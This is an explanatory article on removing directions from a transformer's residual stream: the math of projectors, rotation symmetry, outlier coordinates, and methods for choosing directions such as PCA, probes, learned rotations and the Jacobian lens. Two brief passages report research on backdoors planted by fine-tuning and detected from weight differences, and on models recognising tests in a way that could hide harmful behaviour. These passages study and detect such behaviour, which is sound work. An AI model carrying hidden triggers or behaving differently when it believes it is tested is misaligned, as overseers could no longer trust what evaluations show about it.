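# Removing directions from a transformer's residual stream: how subspace ablation is done and what it shows

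## The residual stream and what it means to remove a direction

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each position, which token comes next. The model keeps a vector of d numbers at every position, and each of the model's layers in turn computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its length d is 768 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much interpretability work, and 5,120 in Meta's LLaMA-2 13B, from 2023.

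Whatever one layer passes to the next goes through this vector. To study how a model represents the language of a text, for example, a researcher can look for the part of the vector that carries that information, delete it, and measure what the model loses. This method is called subspace ablation. A vector of 768 numbers can be divided into parts in infinitely many ways, and splitting it into its individual numbers is only one of them.

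### The stream as a sum

Let e be the embedding, the vector the model looks up for the token at a given position, and let f₁, f₂ and so on be the outputs of the successive blocks. After block n the stream is

x = e + f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

Each layer of GPT-2 small has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. With twelve layers, the final vector is a sum of 25 terms: the initial embedding and the outputs of the 24 blocks. Blocks only add to the vector, so a later block can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. A matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

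### Directions, subspaces and the projector

A direction is a unit vector v in the d-dimensional space of the residual stream. The component of an activation vector x along v is (vᵀx)v, and removing the direction means subtracting this component from x, which leaves x − (vᵀx)v.

To remove several directions at once, take k unit vectors, all perpendicular to one another, and set them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. They form an orthonormal basis of a subspace, which consists of all their combinations, and k is its rank. The matrix VVᵀ is the projector: it extracts the part of x that lies in the subspace. Ablation in its plainest form is then

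x′ = x − VVᵀx

The result has no component along any direction in the subspace, and a second application changes nothing. (Subtracting leaves a zero where the deleted part was; a researcher can also put an average or some other uninformative value there.)

This formula depends on V only through VVᵀ, so rotating the axes can change the result only if it changes the subspace they span. A rotation within the subspace replaces V with VR for some k × k rotation matrix R, and (VR)(VR)ᵀ = VRRᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ. The projector is unchanged, so the ablated vector and everything the model computes afterward are unchanged too. Rotating the axes of a ten-dimensional subspace to make them look interpretable therefore doesn't change the effect of removing it, and removing all ten axes gives no evidence about any single one.

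The choice of which direction to remove can have a large effect. Suppose a stream of width two holds the vector x = (3, 4), of length 5. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, 4), of length 4. Deleting the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 instead removes the component (3.5, 3.5) and leaves (−0.5, 0.5), of length about 0.71. Each deletion removes one of the two dimensions, but the first removes 9 of the 25 units of squared length and the second removes 24.5. Deleting both coordinates or both diagonal directions leaves (0, 0).

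### Why the architecture has almost no preferred axes

The architecture gives little reason to treat the model's own coordinates as the natural pieces to delete. For any d × d rotation Q, we can build a second model that uses different coordinates but produces the same scores. We multiply the embedding, and every matrix that writes to the stream, by Q on the left, so that the stream becomes Qx instead of x. We then multiply every matrix W that reads from the stream, including the unembedding, by Qᵀ on the right. Each reading matrix now computes WQᵀQx = Wx, so each block works with the same internal numbers as before and writes a rotated version of its old output. The stream therefore stays rotated throughout, and the final scores are identical.

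Each block normalises the vector it reads from the stream before using it. RMSNorm, the version in the LLaMA models, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so normalising and rotating give the same result in either order. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT*, which introduces a method for shrinking models by removing directions from them, that rotating the stream of any transformer with this normalisation leaves its output unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match.

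The proof has two conditions. RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that this scaling does not commute with a rotation unless all the gains are equal. The gains must therefore be merged into the next matrix before rotating. LayerNorm, the older version used in GPT-2, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This removes the component of x along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1)/√d, so LayerNorm performs a rank-one subspace ablation every time a block reads the stream. Only rotations that map this direction to itself or its negative leave such a model unchanged. Ashkboos and colleagues remove this restriction by moving the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. RMSNorm can then replace LayerNorm, and any rotation leaves the model unchanged.

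A LayerNorm model therefore has one direction that the architecture singles out. No block receives it, so deleting it from the original model's stream has no effect. The architecture treats all other directions alike. Every model has infinitely many equivalents with identical outputs, and deleting coordinate 17 in one is the same as deleting a direction that mixes several coordinates in another.

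### Trained models favour some coordinates anyway

Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers have values up to 20 times larger than any other. This would be unexpected if features pointed in arbitrary directions, because each large feature would then spread over all d coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its size in each. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model at Anthropic. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the model's 1,280 coordinates reached absolute values above 6, far out in the tails of the distribution. As a more general test, they measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features were randomly oriented, the coordinates should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The trained model's activations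 had a far higher kurtosis, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they were randomly rotated.

They then ruled out two possible causes of the heavy tails. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all orthonormal bases alike left the tails in place. To test whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic was responsible, they rotated the trained model's weights as described above. The model's loss of about 3.02 nats barely changed, which also confirms the symmetry argument in practice. Finally, they trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. These models learned as well as the baseline, and their streams had a kurtosis of 3. In the model whose blocks all shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared inside the blocks, in the basis where the computation took place.

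That left the training algorithm. Adam, the standard optimiser for transformers, scales the update to each weight using a running average of that weight's squared gradients. This scaling depends on the choice of axes because squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating first and then squaring, as Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. Plain gradient descent doesn't square the gradient's entries, so its path rotates along with the model. Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the cause only provisionally, because they had reached it by elimination and could not exclude another mechanism.

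In a post on the forum LessWrong, Caples and Neuhaus compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent, though the latter took about sixteen times as many steps to reach the same loss. They consider the matter settled, and the experiment is strong evidence that Adam was needed to produce the effect in their model.

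Adam looks like a major cause of the outliers, but one that works together with parts of the architecture. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models with a modified attention formula and a normalisation that has a single gain. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 3.0 with a variant of Adam that keeps its running averages in a randomly rotated basis. With the same variant, kurtosis rose to 323 when they restored the ordinary attention formula, and it was 381 with the usual per-coordinate gains. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) kept a standard Adam variant but removed the normalisation layers, with other changes to keep training stable. The outliers shrank by up to four orders of magnitude on their own kurtosis measure.

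The preference for certain axes has a modest practical effect on ablation. It concerns how the axes lie relative to the large components of the stream, and engineers can undo it after training. *QuaRot* (2024), a compression method, rotates a finished model so that its outlier coordinates disappear while its output stays the same. The rotation spreads the large components across all the axes, but deleting the corresponding subspace still does the same damage. Without such a rotation, raw coordinates are a poor sample of directions in general, because a few of them hold far more than their share of the vector's length. A deletion that includes one of these removes much more than its rank suggests.

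### Separate training runs end up in different bases

Any rotation of the stream gives an equally good model, so there is no obvious reason for two training runs to end up with the same one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model with d = 512, trained from different random seeds. Each comparison ran the same text through two models and computed the rotation R that best maps one model's activations onto the other's. The distance of R from the identity matrix (the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries) averaged 31.99. A random rotation would give about √(2 × 512) = 32.00.

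Almost every rotation in 512 dimensions lies at about that distance, so the match alone is weak evidence. McCann also compared the eigenvalues of the fitted rotations with those of random ones and could not tell them apart. But these statistics count all 512 dimensions equally, including those in which the activations hardly vary and so barely constrain the fit. A functional test was more informative. He applied a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary of directions that reconstructs the stream from a few entries at a time, to a model other than the one it came from. From the third of the six layers onward, its reconstructions were worse than predicting the mean. After he applied the rotation, it explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance.

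The rotation does not explain all of the difference between the two models. Even after it was applied, a dictionary entry's activity in the two models had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. The result also comes from a single-author preprint about a very small model. Still, it fits the symmetry argument, and it need not conflict with the outlier coordinates, since a few favoured axes among 512 would barely affect a statistic over the whole matrix. The basis also changes during training. Between an early checkpoint and the final one of a Pythia run, McCann measured a rotation about half as far from the identity as the one between seeds. A matrix V computed on one model is therefore meaningless in a model trained from another seed until someone has aligned the two.

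### What an ablation measures, and three things it may be asked to show

Two numbers usually record the damage. The loss is the average, over many positions in a text, of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and lower is better; a loss of 3.02 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about one in twenty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the ablated model with the intact one instead of with the text. If p is the intact model's distribution over next tokens and q the ablated model's, it is

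KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log [p(i)/q(i)]

summed over the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two agree completely. The two measures can part ways. Say the intact model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong ones 0.4 and 0.1, and the ablation swaps the last two. The loss at that position is 0.69 nats before and after, while the KL divergence is 0.42 nats. An ablation can thus change a good deal of behaviour without touching the loss.

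Researchers draw three different conclusions from such numbers. Take the ability to continue a French text in French, and some subspace S.

The weakest claim is that S is necessary, meaning that the ability fails when S is removed. A second claim is that S is sufficient. The keep-only test checks this by removing everything outside S, which leaves only VVᵀx. Neither claim implies the other. If the stream encodes the text's language in two perpendicular directions and later layers can use either, each direction is sufficient but neither is necessary. If later layers need both, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

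Localisation, the claim that S carries the ability and other subspaces do not, requires more than necessity and sufficiency. The full d-dimensional stream is necessary and sufficient for everything the model does, but this doesn't show where in the stream any ability is located. To localise an ability in S, a researcher has to show that removing other subspaces of the same rank does not harm the ability as much, and that removing S leaves most of the model's other abilities intact. A rise in loss after one deletion is evidence only about necessity.

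## Choosing which directions to test

To test whether a subspace S is necessary for continuing French text in French, researchers first need a candidate for S. They can't try every subspace, so they compute a list of directions, usually with a score for each, and remove directions starting from one end of the list. The score may measure how much the activations vary along a direction, how strongly a weight matrix amplifies it, how well it separates labelled examples, or how much the output changes without it. These scores often rank directions differently, so two researchers who both remove "the ten most important directions" can remove almost unrelated subspaces.

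### Coordinates with unusually large values

The simplest directions to test are the model's own coordinates. A researcher runs some text through the model, records the residual stream at one layer, and ranks the d coordinates by average absolute value or by variance. This needs no fitting, and the ablation overwrites only a few entries of the vector.

In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel described "rogue dimensions", a handful of coordinates with very high variance, and Kovaleva and colleagues reported that ablating an outlier dimension can drastically reduce a model's performance. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) cites both findings as a reason predictions read from intermediate layers can go wrong.

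When deleting one coordinate out of hundreds breaks a model, the damage may be a side effect of normalisation rather than evidence of localisation. Suppose 767 of 768 coordinates have size 1 and the last is 50 on every text, so the last carries no information about the text. The root-mean-square size is then about 2.06, and RMSNorm divides every coordinate by it. Setting the outlier to zero lowers the root-mean-square size to about 1, so every other coordinate reaches the next block at roughly twice its usual size, and the inputs to all later blocks change too.

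The ranking also depends on the basis, and a rotation like QuaRot's would remove the outliers from the list altogether.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't depend on the model's coordinates in this way. Take n activation vectors x₁, …, xₙ from one layer, with mean μ. Their covariance matrix is

C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

and the variance of the activations along a unit vector v is vᵀCv. The principal components are the unit vectors that solve

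Cv = λv

where the eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. The first component has the largest variance of any direction, and each later one has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to those before it. All d components together form a rotated basis. If the whole stream rotates, the components rotate with it, so equivalent versions of a model give equivalent lists.

If we replace the part of each activation that lies in a subspace with its average, the mean squared distance that the activations move equals the total variance in that subspace. Among all subspaces of rank k, ablating the one spanned by the top k components therefore moves the activations the most, and ablating the one spanned by the bottom k moves them the least. We cannot tell from the variance whether later layers use what the ablation removed.

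Centring means subtracting the mean μ first. Without it, the same procedure works on C + μμᵀ, and a large mean can largely determine the first component. Suppose the activations have mean (10, 0) and variance 1 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second. With centring, the second coordinate ranks higher. Without centring, the first coordinate scores 1 + 10² = 101 and the second still scores 4, so the first ranks higher although the activations vary less along it. Setting the first coordinate to zero would move every activation by about 10 units in the same direction and remove little of what distinguishes one activation from another.

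The components also depend on the corpus. A direction that separates French from English could be near the top of the list if the corpus is half French and half English, but it may have almost no variance and end up near the bottom if the corpus is entirely French.

The components also depend on the layer. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of different layers in Pythia 12B and found that layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions that dominate the covariance. With these two excluded, the matrices became steadily less similar as the layers got further apart. They also trained a decoder at each layer to predict the model's final output, then applied it at other layers. This transfer added more loss when the two layers' covariances were less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and added loss was −0.78). Components computed at one layer may therefore be a poor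 choice at another.

PCA can also describe what a single block adds to the stream. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million activation vectors at each site they studied, centred them, and summarised the spread with a measure called effective rank. Let σᵢ be the singular values of the centred data, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the components, and let pᵢ be σᵢ divided by the sum of them all. The effective rank is

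exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The effective rank equals d when every standard deviation is the same and approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. For example, two directions with variances of 100 and 1 have an effective rank of 1.36.

Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60 per cent of d, compared with about 90 per cent for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. The gap appeared across layers, corpora and model families. Wang and colleagues attribute it largely to the attention output projection matrix, which shrinks some directions much more than others.

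They also tested how much the unused dimensions affect the loss. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 4,096, they set an activation to zero and then restored its components from the largest down. For attention outputs, restoring the top 39.1 per cent of dimensions, or about 1,600 directions, recovered over 99 per cent of the lost performance. Feed-forward outputs needed 95.3 per cent of the dimensions and the stream 96.9 per cent. A researcher can therefore delete a large low-variance subspace from an attention block's output with little effect on the loss, whereas in the full stream even the lowest-variance directions affect it measurably.

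### Singular vectors of the weights

Principal components describe the activations and ignore the weights that read them. The singular value decomposition of a weight matrix has the opposite limitation. For a matrix W that reads from the stream, such as the unembedding, it is

W = Σ σᵢ aᵢ vᵢᵀ

The vᵢ are perpendicular unit directions in the stream, the aᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output, and the σᵢ are the singular values, from largest to smallest. Moving the stream one unit along vᵢ moves the output of W by σᵢ along aᵢ, so the σᵢ rank the directions by how much W amplifies them. For a matrix that writes to the stream, the aᵢ are the directions in the stream, and σᵢ measures how strongly the matrix can write along aᵢ.

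The calculation uses only the weights, so it doesn't depend on a corpus, but the singular values don't show how far real activations move along each direction. Any learned gain in the normalisation must first be multiplied into the matrix. A single matrix also covers only one of the model's many readers and writers. Researchers can combine several matrices into one basis, as in the reader-writer PCA discussed later in relation to specificity.

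A small singular value doesn't guarantee a small effect on the prediction. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, finds that the last directions in the unembedding's ranking have effects out of proportion to their singular values (discussed in its own section below). The singular value reflects changes to all tokens' scores equally, while the prediction depends mostly on differences among the few plausible tokens. In Xu's example, a sentence begins "She poured the milk into the", and "cup" and "glass" are both likely to come next. Raising both scores by the same amount doesn't change which of the two is more likely, but a much smaller change in the difference between their scores can.

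The same decomposition works on a change in weights. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to contain backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and took the top singular vectors of the difference at each layer. When they translated these directions into vocabulary tokens, using a refinement of the Jacobian lens described below, a word naming the backdoor appeared among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. Such directions are natural candidates for a deletion test of what fine-tuning added.

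### Directions from labelled examples

Labeled texts let a researcher look for a direction that corresponds to a particular property, such as whether a text is in French or English. The simplest method is to run both groups of texts through the model, average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. The resulting vector, scaled to length one, is the difference-of-means direction. Another method is to train a probe, usually a logistic regression, to tell the two groups apart and use its weight vector as the direction. Both methods normally give one direction per property rather than a ranking of directions across the whole space.

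The difference of means and a linear probe can give very different directions from the same data. Suppose the group means differ by (2, 1), and within each group the variances are 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The difference of means points mostly along the first coordinate, but the groups overlap heavily there, so a good classifier relies on the second. For bell-shaped groups with equal covariance C, the best linear classifier has weights C⁻¹(2, 1) = (0.02, 1), about 62 degrees away from the difference of means. Deleting the difference-of-means direction makes the two group means coincide, while deleting the probe's direction leaves them almost 2 units apart.

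In practice, most probes include a penalty on large weights, which pulls them back toward high-variance directions. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) used both methods on 27 contrasts between word pairs, such as male and female or country and capital. The probes were over 99 per cent accurate on average in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. In Gemma-2-9b, however, 25 of the 27 probes did no better than chance, probably because the activations had not been centred. Directions from the sparse autoencoder still worked in that model. A probe can therefore fail because of how it was trained rather than because the information is missing.

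Subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common, which is useful when the shared part is irrelevant, but it keeps every difference between them, including unintended ones. If the French texts are all news and the English ones all fiction, the direction will mix language with genre. Deleting it could then make the model worse at continuing French news for reasons that have little to do with French. Even a direction that captures just the intended property shows only that the property can be read from the stream. A later section covers whether erasing it changes behaviour.

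### Variance is not influence

A two-dimensional example shows why the choice of score matters. Let the stream be x = (x₁, x₂), where the coordinates are uncorrelated and have mean zero, with variances of 100 and 1. A later layer computes

y = 0·x₁ + 10·x₂

The first principal component is the x₁ direction, which has 100/101, or 99 per cent, of the total variance. Deleting it leaves y unchanged because its readout weight is zero. Deleting x₂ removes only 1 per cent of the variance in the stream, but it reduces the variance of y from 10² × 1 = 100 to zero.

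For a linear readout, deleting a principal component with variance λ and readout weight w reduces the output variance by w²λ. PCA ranks components by λ alone, and the singular values of a reading matrix reflect only the weights, so neither fully measures a component's influence on the output. For example, deleting a component with variance 100 and weight 1 removes 100 units of output variance, as does deleting one with variance 1 and weight 10. If the first component's weight were 0, deleting it would remove none.

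An experiment from May 2026 seems to point the other way. Acharya and colleagues split each of their concept directions into parts lying in the top and bottom tenths of a variance ranking. They then added one part or the other to the stream at four layers and measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on Wikipedia passages. In three of five models, pushing along the high-variance part did more damage:

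| Model | Push strength | Rise in perplexity, high-variance part | Rise in perplexity, low-variance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 11% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | about 18,000% | about 59,000% |

The difference in the last two rows was not statistically significant. At a strength of 20, the low-variance part was far more damaging in Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers also chose which strengths to highlight after seeing all the results. Rises of several hundred per cent or more mean the model has largely stopped working.

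"Variance" in this experiment refers to the rows of the unembedding matrix. The directions are ranked using the average of γγᵀ over a language's tokens, where γ is a token's row in that matrix, so the top directions are the ones those rows amplify most. This corresponds to the readout weight w in the two-dimensional example, not the activation variance λ. The experiment also adds a vector instead of deleting a direction. Adding a vector tests how sensitive the model is to a push, however much the activations naturally vary along that direction, while the size of a deletion depends on that variation. The three positive results therefore suggest that the model is more sensitive to directions with larger readout weights. They are not evidence that deleting the top principal components of the activations does the most damage.

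Acharya and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from the top and bottom tenths of the ranking. The top tenth did better in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. But classifiers using either tenth were only 51 to 64 per cent accurate, compared with 78 to 86 per cent for the full stream. In most of these models, the top directions contain slightly more information about grammar than the bottom ones, but neither end of the ranking contains most of it.

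### Causal basis extraction

Belrose and colleagues scored directions by the measured effect of deleting them. They started from an earlier technique, the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to the stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the later layers. This often gives poor predictions because directions can change meaning between layers. Their tuned lens therefore adds a trained matrix and offset for each layer, which convert its activations into the form the unembedding takes as input. They trained both to make the decoded distribution match the model's final output as closely as possible.

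If f is the lens and h an activation, the influence of a unit vector v is the average of

KL(f(h) ‖ f(h′))

where h′ is h with its component along v fixed at the average value. Causal basis extraction then builds a rotated basis as follows:

1. Find the unit vector v₁ with the greatest influence on the lens's output.
2. Find v₂, the most influential unit vector perpendicular to v₁, and continue in the same way, keeping each new vector perpendicular to all earlier ones.
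3. Sort the finished list by influence, since the numerical search sometimes finds a stronger direction after a weaker one.

The procedure resembles PCA but uses influence instead of variance. The researchers measured influence on a batch of 131,072 tokens. They started each search from the singular vectors of the lens, and the search converged faster than it did from a random start.

A direction can matter to the lens without mattering to the model, because the lens skips all the later layers. To test whether this happens, they fixed each direction at its average in the residual stream at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, at every position at once, and ran the remaining layers. The rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89, and they found no direction with a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. Even the least influential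 directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens.

This is good evidence for the ranking at that layer, although some of the agreement follows from the test's design. If the stream hardly varies along a direction, fixing its component there at the average can barely affect the output of either the lens or the model. Layer 18 is also about three-quarters of the way through a 24-layer model, so few layers remain in which the two outputs could diverge. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the stream's components along the top ten directions with those from another text and compared how the two outputs changed. The changes agreed less well in earlier layers.

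The method takes a lot of compute because it runs a separate search for every dimension of the stream at every layer. Each score also measures the effect of removing a single direction, and the damage from removing ten directions together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Belrose and colleagues suggest optimising a whole k-dimensional subspace at once to reduce the compute. The score would then also measure the effect of the ablation that a researcher wants to run.

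### Learned rotations

Causal basis extraction finds directions that affect the output but doesn't identify what they represent. Distributed alignment search (Geiger et al., 2024) starts from a hypothesis about a variable, such as the language of the text. The researcher writes a small causal model of the task that includes this variable and prepares pairs of inputs that differ in its value. The method rotates the residual stream, reserves some of the rotated coordinates for the variable, and copies those coordinates from one input's run into the other's. It adjusts the rotation until the output changes as the causal model predicts. For example, an English prompt should continue in French when given the coordinates from a French prompt.

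This gives a subspace for one variable without ranking the rest of the stream. It works only if someone has anticipated the mechanism, as Huang and Hahn (2026) point out in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. A flexible search can also overfit its training pairs, so the subspace needs testing on new pairs.

The alternative that Huang and Hahn propose uses neither labels nor a causal model. It relies on the fact that many variables take one value at a time: if the previous token is "the", it can't also be "a". When a subspace contains only one such variable, the activations inside it should form tight groups, and each should have a close neighbour. When it contains pieces of two variables, their many combinations spread the activations out. The method therefore

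- rotates the stream and divides the rotated coordinates into equal blocks
- finds each activation's nearest neighbour within each block
- adjusts the rotation to make those distances smaller
- merges any two blocks that still share too much information.

The first test of this method used a toy model that stored 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one active in each group at a time. The method recovered two six-dimensional subspaces, one for each group.

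For GPT-2 small, they used five pieces of information that earlier studies had traced through the model, such as the identity of the previous token. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from another text and recorded the effect. A Gini coefficient then measured how concentrated the effects were: 0 means that all subspaces had equal effects, and values near 1 mean that one subspace accounted for nearly everything. They consider a score above 0.6 satisfactory. The average scores were:

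| Basis | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Learned rotation | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder directions | 0.56 |
| PCA, top components in the smallest subspace | 0.38 |
| PCA, bottom components in the smallest subspace | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| The model's own coordinates | 0.21 |

The tie in the last two rows fits the symmetry argument of the previous section, since the model's own coordinates were no better than random ones for locating these variables. PCA did better than either but still spread each variable over several subspaces. The learned rotation's lead is probably somewhat exaggerated, because its score comes from the best of several settings and the other methods had to use the subspace sizes it selected. Before any adjustment for subspace size or variance, the autoencoder clusters scored higher in two of the five tests.

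Researchers tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts that contradict the model's knowledge, such as a statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model can then answer from memory or copy the prompt. Replacing one 256-dimensional subspace with activations from a run where memory was of no use made the model copy the prompt every time. Replacing it with activations from a run that disrupted copying left the rate of answers from memory unchanged. A separate 64-dimensional subspace affected copying but not memory. These results come closer to showing localisation than a single damaging deletion would, because each subspace affected one ability and not the other. But nobody has mapped the full mechanism in this model, so the researchers are cautious about what the two subspaces do.

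### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary, according to how a change in the stream affects the model's tendency to produce that token now or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, came out on 6 July. The calculation starts from the matrix

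J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

where h(t) is the stream at the chosen layer and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final stream at the same or a later position t′. Each entry is a derivative: it gives the change in one coordinate of the final stream per small change in one coordinate of the earlier stream. The average runs over positions and 1,000 prompts. If u is a token's row in the unembedding, its direction is v = Jᵀu. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* derives a simple interpretation: its supplement (2026) shows that v is the direction in which a small push raises the token's average score fastest.

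If J is the identity matrix, this reduces to the logit lens. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, computing J takes one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt. J only has to be computed once per model. At any position, the lens ranks tokens by how well the current activation lines up with each token's direction.

A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so these token directions may span the entire stream, and removing them all could remove everything. Gurnee and colleagues instead approximate each activation by a sum of a few token directions, usually no more than 25, with non-negative coefficients. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance.

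A small part of a direction can have most of its effect. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction for each item and split it into a J-space part, which held a median of 6 to 7 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. They then swapped the chosen item for another along just one of the two parts, after scaling both to the same size. Swapping along the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

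The naming task favours the lens, since its directions come from effects on output tokens. A second experiment is more informative because the model never outputs the concept. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out "spider" but outputs only the number. Although the J-space part of the hidden concept has low variance, swapping it across 90 such prompts changed the answer to match the new concept 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when the researchers also held the J-space part at its original value.

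For the broader ablation, Gurnee and colleagues removed the residual stream's components along the ten most active token directions at each position, across a band of layers. They excluded directions for tokens among the intact model's ten most likely next outputs, so that the ablation wouldn't simply delete the answer. The model still wrote fluently, understood its input and made many routine inferences, but it had trouble with more complex internal reasoning. Narrower ablations removed directions for tokens such as "fake" and "fictional", which were signs that the model recognised a test. This could expose harmful behaviour that had been hidden. These results support a division between reasoning that depends on the J-space and more automatic processing. They don't show that reasoning occupies a fixed subspace, because the ten deleted directions change from one position to the next.

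In an experiment relevant to the French example, researchers in the same study swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that a Spanish passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers found the same pattern across eight passages. The direction that controls which language the model names is therefore a poor candidate for the one that controls its ability to write in that language.

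The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. Its derivatives describe the effects of small changes, while an ablation can be a large one. Averaging can also hide a direction that raises a token's score in half of all contexts and lowers it in the other half. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) finds that the average mostly reflects effects on nearby positions, and proposes a correction. Petrowitsch and colleagues used another refinement for their backdoor experiments. It computes a separate average for each of eight clusters of activations, then weights the clusters by how well they reveal intermediate steps on a set of labelled tasks. This reduces noise but makes the directions depend on the choice of tasks.

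### Matching the directions to the question

Centred PCA is a sensible starting point for finding out how many dimensions a model needs for ordinary text. It covers the whole residual stream, takes little compute, and ranks directions by how far removing them moves the activations. The components should be computed from the same layer and the same kind of text as the test. It also helps to delete directions from both ends of the ranking, because a low-variance direction may have a large readout weight.

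Singular vectors are useful for studying the role of one component or one round of fine-tuning, because they connect the directions to specific weights. The model's own coordinates are worth testing mainly when the outliers themselves are the subject, as in work on low-precision arithmetic.

Finding directions for an ability such as continuing French text takes labelled examples or a learned rotation. With labels, the difference of means is a better first choice for ablation than a probe's direction, because deleting it removes the average difference between French and English activations, while deleting the probe's direction may leave most of that difference in place. Distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation, is more demanding but trains on the behaviour itself, so it can separate writing French from naming the language. The Jacobian lens suits questions about concepts the model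 could put into words, including those it uses in reasoning without stating them.

Causal basis extraction is the most direct way to find directions with a large effect on the output, whatever they represent. Because it selects directions whose deletion does damage, researchers should expect damage when they delete those directions again. The result is informative only on texts that weren't used in the selection, and even then it shows that the directions matter without identifying which ability they serve.

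## Carrying out the removal: replacement value, layer and position

After choosing a subspace, researchers must decide what to replace it with, and at which layers and token positions. These choices can determine whether the subspace looks essential or dispensable.

With V as before, the general operation is

x′ = x − VVᵀ(x − m)

where m is a replacement vector. Everything outside the subspace stays as it was, and inside it the content of m takes the place of the content of x. Setting m = 0 gives the plain deletion x − VVᵀx. Only the part of m inside the subspace affects the result, so choosing a replacement for a subspace of rank k means choosing k numbers.

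### What to put in place of the deleted part

Zero ablation sets m to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the average activation over a set of texts. Resample ablation takes m from another text chosen at random. If the researcher instead chooses a text that differs from the original in only one respect, the operation is usually called activation patching or counterfactual ablation.

Suppose a later layer reads a single direction with weight 1, and the activations along it have mean 10 and variance 4. We can measure the damage as the mean squared change in what the layer reads. Replacing the activation with zero gives 10² + 4 = 104, and replacing it with the mean gives 4. Resampling gives 8, because the original value and its replacement both vary. Of the 104 from zeroing, 100 comes from removing the mean, which is the same for every text and so carries no information about any of them.

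No constant does better than the mean in this example. In a real transformer the later layers aren't linear, so the best constant may not be the mean. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose finding it by gradient descent, starting from the mean and minimising the average difference between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's.

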